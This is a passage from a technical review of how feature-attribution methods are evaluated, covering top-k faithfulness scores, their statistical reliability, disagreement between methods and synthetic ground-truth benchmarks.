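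Using the predicted label instead of the true one is therefore enough to stop this leak. But the selection may still make the predicted class look too certain, so they also change what the attribution measures. Their method SHAP-KL computes Shapley values, but the worth of a set of features is how closely it reproduces the full set of label probabilities:

$$v(S) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_S)}$$

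Here $p$ is an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match, so a feature gets no credit for raising the confidence above its original level. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output these values in one pass.

This fixes the overconfidence but not the problem with duplicates. For the three-word review, SHAP-KL gives 0.189 to each of A and A′ and 0.117 to B, so its top two words are still the duplicates.

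### Results on three clinical datasets

Jethani and colleagues compared ten methods on detecting a conduction fault in heart recordings, grading damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, and predicting readmission within 30 days from hospital discharge notes. They measured the evaluator's log-likelihood for the true label as they increased the share of visible features from 0 to 100 per cent.

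On all three datasets, many methods that received the true label scored higher with part of the input than with all of it. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly stayed below the full-input score, but each rose slightly above it on one dataset. Theory rules out a leak for these two methods, so their excess must be evaluator error. The other methods rose further above the full-input score, so evaluator error probably explains only part of their excess.

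The table shows the averaged log-likelihoods when the methods explained the predicted label instead. Values closer to zero are better. SHAP-S and FastSHAP are the versions of SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL that explain a single class.

| Method | Heart recordings | Retina | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
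| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | training failed |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | not applicable |

Training on a target closer to the score improved results on heart recordings and retinal images, most clearly for FastSHAP-KL on retinal images. On discharge notes, however, both single-class versions did slightly better. REAL-X, which is also trained to reproduce the label probabilities, came first on heart recordings and ninth of ten on retinal images.

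A method can thus have a well-matched target and still score poorly. Jethani and colleagues pointed out that none of these methods optimises the score itself, because selecting the top features is a hard cut that gives no gradient. They called for methods that optimise it more directly, and several have since appeared.

### Explainers trained on the evaluation score

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, trained a network to explain classifiers of images, text and tables. For each input, they collected explanations from up to 14 existing methods and kept only those that did well on all ten faithfulness scores. They first trained the network to imitate these explanations, then shifted to training it so that the summed attributions of any set of features would correlate with the change in output when that set is removed.

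DeepFaith had the best average rank in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and classifier, and tied for first in the other two. But Guo and colleagues ranked the methods by the same ten scores they had used to filter the training explanations, so no score was held out. They also ran LIME and Kernel SHAP with ten samples per explanation, which is far too few to estimate a separate coefficient for each word of a typical film review.

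Guo and colleagues also prove that an attribution meeting the second goal perfectly would be optimal on all ten scores. It would have to give each feature a number so that the sums of these numbers put every set of features in the right order. Such numbers may not exist, as in the three-word review. Removing B lowers the confidence more than removing A′ does, so B needs a higher number than A′. But removing A and A′ together lowers it more than removing A and B, so A′ needs a higher number than B.

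Most of the benefit seems to come from imitation. For a transformer that classifies film reviews, the network's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.189 after full training, 0.192 with imitation alone and 0.708 with the correlation goal alone.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) presents AHA, a network trained directly on the deletion and insertion scores. It replaces pixel sorting with a smooth approximation, much as L2X does with the choice of k features. Training takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards, but each new explanation takes 0.016 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for MDA, an earlier method that optimises the scores separately for each image.

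AHA is trained to rank square regions, whose size and position change at random during training, instead of single pixels. *Learn to Rank* warns that sorting single pixels could let AHA exploit fine patterns that trigger weaknesses of the particular classifier. Training also penalises isolated bright spots.

The table compares AHA and MDA with TIS and ViT-CX, two methods that measure the effect of hiding image patches and do not optimise the scores. The classifier is a vision transformer. MAS is a version of insertion minus deletion that also accounts for the size of the attributions, and ROAD fills removed pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours. The first three columns use the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and the last uses all 50,000 validation images.

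| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD | Confidence lost under soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 | 15.9% |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 | 48.7% |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 | 11.2% |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 | 12.5% |

AHA leads TIS by 0.151 on the score it trained for, but by only 0.012 on ROAD. On the same two scores, MDA goes from leading TIS by 0.059 to trailing it by 0.045. Optimised methods lose much, but not all, of their advantage when the fill-in changes. Their large lead on MAS is weaker evidence because MAS is so similar to the training target and MDA also tunes the size of its attributions.

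The last column shows the average percentage drop in confidence when each image is multiplied by its attribution map, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Both optimised methods do worse here than TIS and ViT-CX, and MDA does very badly. Three extra optimisation steps on each test image reduce AHA's average drop to 12.5 per cent, about level with ViT-CX. This score is also biased, since it favours broad maps over concentrated ones. A map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the image unchanged and get a perfect result.

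One experiment in *Learn to Rank* suggests that optimising the score can also help a method find the feature a classifier relies on. The researchers retrained the classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and it learned to rely on the circle. AHA, trained on the old classifier, at first marked ordinary features of sunglasses. After a few optimisation steps against the new classifier, it marked the circle instead.

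### A high insertion score by another route

The results are more worrying when an optimiser works on masks without AHA's precautions. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) builds such an optimiser to see what gets a high insertion score. For each share of the image to be kept, the optimiser adjusts a soft mask to raise the predicted class's score. Each smaller mask must lie inside the next larger one, and the average of all the masks gives the final pixel ranking.

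The optimiser got the highest insertion score on every network tested, with maps that look like scattered noise. It could also produce the target class from entirely black images, which contain no evidence for any class.

Zhang and McMillan then looked inside the networks. For each photograph, they switched off channels near the end of the network, always taking the one that lowered the confidence most, until less than half of the original confidence was left. They kept the same channels switched off while they repeated the insertion test, and calculated

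$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score without these channels}}{\text{insertion score with the whole network}}$$

$\rho$ should be low if the model uses the same channels for the selected pixels as for the complete photograph. It was about 0.8 for the unconstrained optimiser, so most of the score remained. Zhang and McMillan conclude that the model gets the right label from the selected pixels through features it hardly used in the original prediction.

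$\rho$ might also be high because the partial images produce a much stronger signal than the photograph did, since the optimiser pushes the class score as high as it can. Switching off enough channels to halve the confidence on the photograph might then be too weak an intervention. The black images don't have this problem and are the more convincing evidence.

Their remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the complete photograph. The maps become coherent and depend on the original channels again. Insertion scores remain high but are lower than the unconstrained optimiser's, and the difference is roughly the part of the score that came from exploiting the network. A benchmark based only on outputs would still rank the unconstrained maps first.

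### The same question inside language models

In closely related work, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes a language model's answer to its internal parts instead of its input words. It learns one ranking of the parts by drawing a new k at every training step and optimising the answer when only the top k parts work normally. This avoids tuning a selection to one particular k, though a single ranking still can't be the best at every k.

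They also prove that a single training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients, which can therefore be seen as the first step of the optimisation their method continues.

On a public benchmark for this task, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the reduced model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, divided by the full model's preference. A reduced model that behaved exactly like the full one would score about 1. The winning selections therefore exaggerate the model's preference several times over, which the benchmark counts as better.

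Arora and colleagues recognise that this score has no upper limit and gives little weight to small selections. They add a second measure that records only whether the right answer stays ahead and gives small selections more weight. Exaggerating the preference does not raise this second score, and their method did well on it too.

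## Do top-k scores separate methods from one another and from chance?

Many published rankings of attribution methods are based on small differences in score. In *Learn to Rank*, the trained explainer AHA led the next method by 0.012 on ROAD, and in the first benchmark L2X led the gradient-based method Taylor by 0.017 on digits. A difference like this is informative about the methods only if they score clearly above randomly chosen features and the difference is larger than the chance variation of the test. The order of the methods should also stay the same with other inputs, another training run, another model or another reasonable score.

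### Sampling error in the L2X results

Post-hoc accuracy is a share of test inputs, so it has the same kind of sampling error as an opinion poll. If a method preserves the label on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn inputs, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Chen and colleagues report no intervals, but their figures are enough to calculate them.

| Test of L2X | Inputs | Result | 95% interval, in points |
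|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 words | 25,000 | 90.8% | ±0.4 |
| Digits, 4 patches | 1,984 | 95.8% | ±0.9 |
| People judging 10 words | 500 | 84.4% | ±3.2 |
| People judging 1 sentence | 500 | 77.4% | ±3.7 |

In the human tests, ten words scored 1.1 points higher than full reviews, but the margin of error on that difference is about 6.1 points either way because the full-review score comes from only 200 reviews. That margin doesn't account for the differences between the two tests.

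When two methods explain the same inputs, a paired test is more precise than a comparison of two separate intervals. It ignores the inputs on which both methods preserve the label or both lose it. If the methods are equally good, each remaining input is like a coin toss. Let $b$ be the number of inputs on which only one method succeeds and $c$ the number on which only the other does. The gap, measured in standard errors, is

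$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

On the digits, L2X lost the label on about 83 images and Taylor on about 117, so $b - c$ is 34. We can't calculate $b + c$ from the published scores, but it is between 34, if Taylor also lost the label on every image that L2X did, and 200, if they never lost it on the same image. That puts $z$ between 2.4 and 5.8, above the usual threshold of 1.96, so L2X's small lead is unlikely to be due to which images were in the test set.

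Gradient × Input's lead on digits in Liang and colleagues' study was about four images out of 992, which could be due to chance. Even if the two methods had the same outcome on every other image, all four would favor one method or the other by chance one time in eight.

For comprehensiveness and other scores based on confidence, the paired test takes the difference between the two methods' scores on each input and compares the average difference with its standard error. Large tables need more caution because they allow many comparisons. With 15 methods and nine scores, as in the study by Kavak and Wachinger, there are 945 pairwise comparisons, and about 47 would appear significant at the 5 per cent level even if none of the methods differed.

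### Variation between runs

A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation that comes from training. L2X's selector starts from random weights, so a second training run could produce a somewhat better or worse selector. Chen and colleagues report one score per experiment, so the paired test above applies to one trained selector and one trained classifier. Comparing the training methods themselves requires training several selectors and treating each as a single observation. If the scores of five runs have a standard deviation of one point, the 95 per cent interval for their average is about 1.2 points either way.

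LIME and Kernel SHAP need no training, but they draw random samples, so their attributions can change when someone repeats them on the same input and classifier. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measures this with the Jaccard distance between the top-k sets $A$ and $B$ of two runs:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no features in common. Two runs can produce numerically close attributions but different sets, for example when several features are almost tied at the cutoff.

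A single random draw of features can give a correlation with the wrong sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) attributes a model's output to its internal features instead of to words or pixels. It draws 20 features at random and correlates their attributed importance with the effect of changing them. In the original draw, the correlation for SHAP on one type of model was −0.083. Over ten draws it averaged +0.264, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.149 to 0.382. The standard deviation between draws was 0.184, which isn't surprising with so few features, since rank correlations between two unrelated lists of 20 have a standard deviation of about 0.23.

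A retrained classifier may actually use different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. If two words carry the same evidence, which one the model relies on more may change from one training run to the next. A faithful attribution must then change too. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures how far the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features overlap between similarly accurate models. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the attribution method is faulty. For a benchmark, it matters more whether the same method scores best on each retrained classifier.

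### Random selections in ERASER

Hsia and colleagues are among the few who report scores for random selections alongside those for real methods on several text datasets. The table shows their scores for the top 10 per cent of tokens on ordinary classifiers, before they added the wrapper that inflates them. Each cell gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

| Dataset | Attention | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
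|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.26 / 0.08 | 0.38 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.06 |
| BoolQ | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.09 / −0.08 | 0.01 / 0.06 |
| MultiRC | 0.28 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.23 | 0.10 / 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.21 |
| FEVER | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.23 | 0.04 / 0.24 |

On film reviews, comprehensiveness separates all three methods from chance, but sufficiency does not. Keeping only a random tenth of the review lowers confidence by 0.06, which is less than the drop from keeping the tenth chosen by attention or integrated gradients. This may be because a long review repeats its verdict, so a random tenth probably includes some of the repetitions.

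The random row for film reviews may be a copying error, since it is identical to the one for BoolQ. The appendix gives a different comprehensiveness score for random selections on BoolQ, 0.73, but that figure doesn't fit the total printed beside it. The attention and integrated gradients rows for Evidence Inference and FEVER are also identical to each other.

Two other averages suggest that the error is in the film-review row. Hsia and colleagues give the classifier's average confidence on film reviews as 0.858 for the selected words alone and 0.777 for the rest of the review. If these are averages over all four kinds of selection, adding the average sufficiency to the first gives a confidence of 0.92 on full reviews, and adding the average comprehensiveness to the second gives 0.98. These two results should be equal. They would be if the random sufficiency were about 0.31 instead of 0.06,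 which would also put random selections last. This is only weak evidence, because the averages may cover fewer methods.

Other results make it doubtful that random words beat attention. Random selections do worst on both scores for MultiRC, the only dataset in the table without a duplicated row. On Zhou and Shah's short film-review sentences, the model lost about twice as much confidence with random rankings as with the worst real method.

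### Scores close to their limit

Even when random selections score worst, the real methods may score close to one another. On Zhou and Shah's sentences, for example, five of the six real methods had a sufficiency between 0.020 and 0.044. This is a ceiling effect, in which most methods score near the best possible value because the test is easy, leaving only small gaps between them.

We can adjust for this by measuring how much of the distance between the random score $r$ and the best possible score $m$ a method covers:

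$$\frac{s-r}{m-r}$$

In Treviso and Martins' tests, attention's advantage over random words was more similar on IMDB and AG News than the raw scores suggest. Its lead was five times as large on IMDB, but it closed 79 per cent of the gap between the random-word score and the highest possible score there, compared with 68 per cent on AG News.

The adjustment doesn't make an easy test more informative, because it also magnifies the noise. A one-point error in the score is 13 per cent of the available distance on AG News, compared with 3 per cent on IMDB.

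### How often a score prefers a real explanation to a random one

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used the comparison with chance to test the scores themselves. They explained a classifier's prediction on a text with a randomly chosen method, then made a second explanation by giving every word a random number between 0 and 1. A score's diagnosticity is the share of these pairs in which the real explanation is rated better than the random one. The methods were LIME, occlusion, and two versions each of gradient saliency and integrated gradients. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers.

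| Score | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Attributions track confidence as words return in order | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Attributions track the effect of removing single words | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Label changes when the top word is removed | 8.1% | 10.5% |

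Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best on average, and they need only five runs of the classifier per explanation. Comprehensiveness clearly beat sufficiency for BERT. For the convolutional network, the gap of 0.4 points between them is too small to mean much, since each average has a sampling error of about half a point either way.

The very low figures in the last row are mostly due to ties. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so the real and the random explanation usually both score 0, and a tie counts against the score. In Zhou and Shah's data, removing the top word changed the label in 25.5 per cent of sentences for LIME and 3.4 per cent for random rankings. If a tie counted as half a win, LIME's estimated win rate over random rankings would be $0.5 + (0.255 - 0.034)/2$, or 61 per cent, so the score is weak but better than chance.

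A diagnosticity of 76 per cent means that comprehensiveness fails to rate the real explanation above the random one for about one text in four, so it is a poor check on a single explanation. Averages are much more reliable, because over 100 texts a real method with this win rate would almost never do worse than random explanations. The test also assumes that every real attribution is better than a random one. If a method produces a bad explanation for some text, the random one should score higher, but Chan and colleagues count this as an error. A score that reliably detects random explanations may also be unable to rank two good methods.

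Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, repeated the test with five attribution methods and four datasets and got much lower figures. Comprehensiveness gave the real explanation the better score in 39.4 per cent of cases, and sufficiency did so in 34.9 per cent. Both figures are below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, but Zhao and Aletras used versions of the scores that treat any rise in confidence as no change, so two explanations can tie. These versions also divide by the confidence lost on an empty input, so a score is undefined if the empty input gets at least as much confidence as the full text. Ties and undefined scores could both have lowered the figures, though we can't tell by how much.

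Their own scores use soft masking, which hides random parts of each word's vector instead of whole words. These scores reached 52.9 per cent for comprehensiveness and 46.2 per cent for sufficiency. Part of the improvement may come from fewer ties, since random masking makes two explanations unlikely to get exactly the same score.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to language models' written explanations. It edits the models to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, which are a harder test than random numbers.

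### Rankings that change from image to image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether a score ranks methods in the same order on every image. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, one convolutional network and four methods: gradient saliency, Gradient × Input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score back through the layers. For each image, they removed pixels one at a time in order of relevance, averaged the fall in confidence over the first $L$ removals, and ranked the methods by that average.

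They measured the agreement between these rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing. It compares the observed disagreement between images, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random.

| Pixels removed ($L$) | Most relevant first, mean colour | Most relevant first, random colours | Least relevant first, mean colour | Least relevant first, random colours |
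|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Agreement rises with the number of removed pixels in every column. Removing 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels probably changes the confidence so little that the ranking depends on tiny differences. Even the highest value is far below 0.65, which Tomsett and colleagues give as a common lower limit for reliable agreement. They conclude that an average score poorly predicts which method will do best on a new image.

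This does not mean that the average itself is unreliable. Consider two methods, one of which wins on a share $p$ of a large number of images. Two randomly chosen images disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the chance level is one half, so

$$\alpha = 1 - 4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

An alpha of 0.37 corresponds to a method that wins on 80 per cent of images, and an alpha of 0.07 to one that wins on 63 per cent. To reach 0.65, a method would have to win on 90 per cent. At either of the two lower values, 10,000 images would leave no doubt about the overall winner. Low alpha is therefore a serious problem for judging a single explanation, but a large benchmark can still rank methods precisely by their average scores.

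It matters more when the benchmark is small. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) calculated alpha for 12 methods, eight scores and five image datasets, using 100 to 200 images from each dataset. They also tested whether adding masked images to the classifier's training and using focal loss would make the rankings more consistent. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the classifier already gets right with high confidence.

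Alpha rose by 0.067 on average, but not for every score. On photographs of cars, it rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for the confidence lost when a mask hides the important regions, but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for the confidence lost when the mask hides the unimportant ones.

Gomez and Mouchère also estimated what share of the images they needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding the same winner. For four methods based on altering the image, they needed 70 per cent with ordinary training and 76 per cent with the new training, even though alpha had risen for this group. The share needed can rise along with alpha because alpha depends on the whole ranking, while the winner depends mainly on the gap between the best methods. The estimate treats each method's share of wins in the sample as its true share, so it is too low when two methods are close.

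Rankings can also be consistent but wrong. When Tomsett and colleagues added an edge detector that doesn't use the network, the highest alpha rose from 0.37 to 0.48 because the detector ranked low on most images. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of their tests, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a valid score.

### Scores that reverse the order

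Tomsett and colleagues found that the edge detector did badly when they removed the most relevant pixels first, but was among the best methods when they removed the least relevant first. Gradient × Input showed the opposite pattern, ranking first in the first test and last in the second with mean-colour masking. The order of methods also depended on the colour that replaced the removed pixels, as Picard and colleagues later found for deletion on ImageNet.

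Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. First, an edge detector gives low values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Second, Gradient × Input and SHAP give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class, so removing those pixels first should raise the network's confidence. But its confidence was already above 99 per cent on 59 per cent of the images, so it could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80 per cent, both methods again did better than random.

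Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the two removal scores across images, and for SHAP the correlation was 0.77. This is closer to disagreement than agreement, because a large fall in confidence is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are removed first. The correlation probably arises because some images lose their label easily whichever pixels are removed. Ranking the methods within each image avoids this problem, because all methods are then compared on the same image.

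Different scores can also rank attribution methods in opposite orders on text. Chan and colleagues compared four attributions of one classifier's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's attribution was the best by the share of words removed before the label changed and the worst by sufficiency, and occlusion's was the reverse. Sarpong and Commey say such conflicts are common and advise researchers to report them.

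Some methods lead on many scores. In Kavak and Wachinger's comparison of 15 methods, integrated gradients averaged over several noise baselines came first on seven of nine scores and second on the other two. This was their own method. The scores are also not fully independent, because all the masking tests used the same mean colour. Even so, a lead on nearly every score is better evidence than a lead on one.

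### How much the selections overlap

Two methods that select the same k features get the same top-k score, so a benchmark can separate methods only where their selections differ. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often selections differ. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The same number called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

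Krishna and colleagues compared six methods using several measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings.

Feature agreement and rank agreement both need a random baseline. If two methods each pick $k$ of $d$ features at random, their feature agreement averages $k/d$ and their rank agreement averages $1/d$. COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, has seven features, and Krishna and colleagues mostly used $k = 5$. Any two selections of five then share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.60. Random selections average 0.71. On AG News they used $k = 11$, a quarter of the average text length, so random selections would average about 0.25. Gradient saliency and Gradient × Input reached 0.61 there, well above chance.

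Rank agreement on AG News was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues overstate the problem when they interpret this as disagreement on more than 90 per cent of the top features, because rank agreement also depends on the order of the features. Suppose two methods select the same 11 words, but one puts the last word first and moves the others down one place. Their rank agreement is 0, even though their feature agreement is 1 and their post-hoc accuracy with k = 11 is identical.

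On photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they ranked superpixels or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95 per cent of their top superpixels, so their top-k scores could hardly differ. The single-pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, varied k directly. They applied six methods to a DistilBERT classifier of sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens. Their measure averages, over all tokens that at least one method selects, the share of methods that select the token. For two methods with $o$ tokens in common, it equals

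$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{2k-o}$$

This score can't fall below 0.5, even when the selections have nothing in common. It also rises with k by chance alone. For 21 tokens, random selections would score about 0.55 at k = 4 and 0.66 at k = 10.

Agreement rose with k for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement on COMPAS fell as k grew, but the two results are compatible because larger selections inevitably share more features, while exact positions become harder to match further down the ranking.

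The two studies conflict on which methods agree. On news articles, Krishna and colleagues found more agreement among gradient-based methods than between LIME and SHAP. Kamp and colleagues found the most agreement between LIME and a version of SHAP, and the least in pairs that included integrated gradients or Gradient × Input. The data, the classifiers and the versions of SHAP all differed, so neither pattern can be generalized to the methods themselves.

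Kamp and colleagues also let k vary by sentence and method, counting only tokens whose attribution is above average and higher than that of both neighbours. Agreement between Gradient × Input and the other methods was then 0.10 higher than with k = 1 and 0.02 higher than with k = 4, but there was no gain over fixed values above 5. Some of the improvement may come from larger selections, since the procedure picked 7.3 tokens on average for integrated gradients. A follow-up study, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), warns that too large a k raises agreement artificially by adding unimportant tokens.

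Two methods with low overlap can still get similar scores, because they may select different words that support the same label equally well. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a reason to check an explanation further, but notes that methods that agree can all be wrong, so high overlap doesn't show that the selection is right.

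## Do the methods that score well find features known to matter?

Researchers can directly check whether a method selected the right features only if they already know which features those are. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that human-drawn boxes around objects don't settle this, because an attribution that highlights the object could be judged correct even when the network used something else. Researchers therefore construct their own data or networks, so that they know the right features and can compare each attribution with them.

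Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish answer keys that list the features determining the labels in the data from those that list the features determining the model's output. Faithfulness concerns the model's output, but the features behind the labels are much easier to write down, so each common design relies on an assumption about the model.

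| Source of the answer key | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Data generated by a known formula | The trained model uses the features in the formula and ignores the rest |
| A network with weights set by hand | Attribution methods behave similarly on trained networks |
| Marks planted in real photographs or texts | The trained model uses the mark |

### Four formulas with ten features

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four datasets of the first kind. Each input consists of ten numbers, only some of which determine the probability of label 1. That probability is proportional to the exponential of the expression in the table. All the numbers come from a standard normal distribution, except $X_1$ in the switching dataset, which is near 3 or −3.

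| Dataset | Expression | True features | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | $X_1X_2$ | 1 and 2 | DeepLIFT, SHAP, L2X |
| Orange skin | $X_1^2+X_2^2+X_3^2+X_4^2-4$ | 1 to 4 | all nearly perfect, L2X and LIME most stable |
| Nonlinear additive | $-100\sin(2X_1)+2\lvert X_2\rvert+X_3+e^{-X_4}$ | 1 to 4 | L2X |
| Switching | orange skin on features 2 to 5, or nonlinear additive on 6 to 9, depending on $X_1$ | 1 and the four in use | L2X |

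DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences back to the features. The comparison also included gradient saliency and Taylor.

Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on each dataset and set k to the number of true features. For each of 10,000 inputs, they ranked all ten features by attribution and took the median rank of the true ones. A perfect attribution gives a median rank of 1.5 with two true features, 2.5 with four and 3 with five.

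A method can miss an important feature and still get the best possible median rank. In the switching dataset, if a method ranks the four features in use first and $X_1$ last, the true features have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the median is still 3. L2X could have left $X_1$ out of every selection without worsening its score.

The features known to matter may also not be the ones the network uses. Chen and colleagues assumed from the error rate that each network had learned the important features. But in the nonlinear additive formula, the first term can reach 100, while the other three add up to about 3 on average. A classifier that used only $X_1$ would choose the same label as the best possible classifier on about 99 per cent of inputs. A low error rate therefore can't show that the network learned to use the other three features. If it didn't, a faithful attribution would rank them no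 higher than noise and get a poor score.

### A feature that decides which others matter

*Have We Learned to Explain?* tests for the omission that the median rank hides. Its three datasets have 11 standard normal features. The first ten form three groups, with formulas like those of Chen and colleagues:

- Features 1 and 2 follow the XOR formula.
- Features 3 to 6 follow the orange-skin formula.
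- Features 7 to 10 follow a nonlinear additive formula with a much smaller sine term, so that one feature no longer dominates.

Each dataset uses two of these groups, and the sign of $x_{11}$ controls which group determines the label. This makes $x_{11}$ a branching feature, which the paper calls a control flow feature. It matters for every input, but it appears in none of the three formulas. The methods explain the labels in the data directly, so the answer key does not depend on what another classifier has learned.

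A lemma in the paper predicts that jointly trained selectors will omit $x_{11}$. Suppose the label's probabilities follow a decision tree, and each branch ends in a formula with its own set of features. If the selector and predictor are trained together with a penalty for each selected feature, their best solution omits features that appear only in the branching decisions.

The proof compares a selector that shows $x_{11}$ and the group in use with one that shows only the group. The first selector's predictor uses $x_{11}$ to choose the right formula and outputs the exact probability. The second selector's predictor can identify the formula from the visible group, so it outputs the same probability, and the selector is penalized for one fewer feature. In L2X, where k is fixed, showing $x_{11}$ doesn't improve the predictions either, and the objective favors omitting it when k is too small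 to include both $x_{11}$ and the whole group.

In the first dataset, the XOR group sets the label when $x_{11}$ is negative, and the probability of label 1 is then $1/(1+e^{x_1x_2})$. For an input with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_{11} = -0.5$, this probability is 0.12. A jointly trained selector passes only $x_1$ and $x_2$ to its predictor, which still outputs 0.12.

An exact evaluator, which draws no conclusions from the choice of features, must allow for both signs of $x_{11}$. If $x_{11}$ were positive, the hidden features 3 to 6 would set the label, and the probability of label 1 would average 0.56. The evaluator therefore outputs 0.34, the average of 0.12 and 0.56. Its confidence in label 0 falls from 0.88 to 0.66, but it still predicts label 0.

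This is why omitting $x_{11}$ hardly lowers accuracy. When features 3 to 6 are in use, the omission never changes the evaluator's label, because the hidden XOR formula averages exactly 0.5. When the XOR group is in use, the label changes only if $x_1x_2$ is between 0 and about 0.22, where the two labels are almost equally likely. Over the whole dataset, never showing $x_{11}$ lowers an exact evaluator's accuracy on the true labels by only about 0.4 percentage points, which is about the standard error of an accuracy measured on the 10,000 test inputs.

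The table gives the results for the three datasets in order, in per cent.

| Method | Selects $x_{11}$ | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100 / 100 / 100 | 70.1 / 71.5 / 79.6 | 68.6 / 71.2 / 79.3 |
| L2X | 24.3 / 31.2 / 61.5 | 67.1 / 70.5 / 76.7 | 68.4 / 70.1 / 76.9 |
| INVASE | 41.1 / 47.2 / 37.6 | 71.3 / 71.4 / 80.6 | 66.8 / 69.2 / 78.8 |
| BASE-X | 35.0 / 24.5 / 27.2 | 71.0 / 71.2 / 80.6 | 68.5 / 68.8 / 78.7 |

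INVASE and BASE-X beat REAL-X on the first and third datasets when each method is scored by the accuracy of its own predictor, although they usually left out $x_{11}$, a feature that matters for every input. REAL-X ranks first on all three datasets when the methods are scored with EVAL-X. However, it leads BASE-X on the first dataset by only 0.1 points, or ten inputs out of 10,000, even though BASE-X omitted $x_{11}$ for almost two-thirds of inputs.

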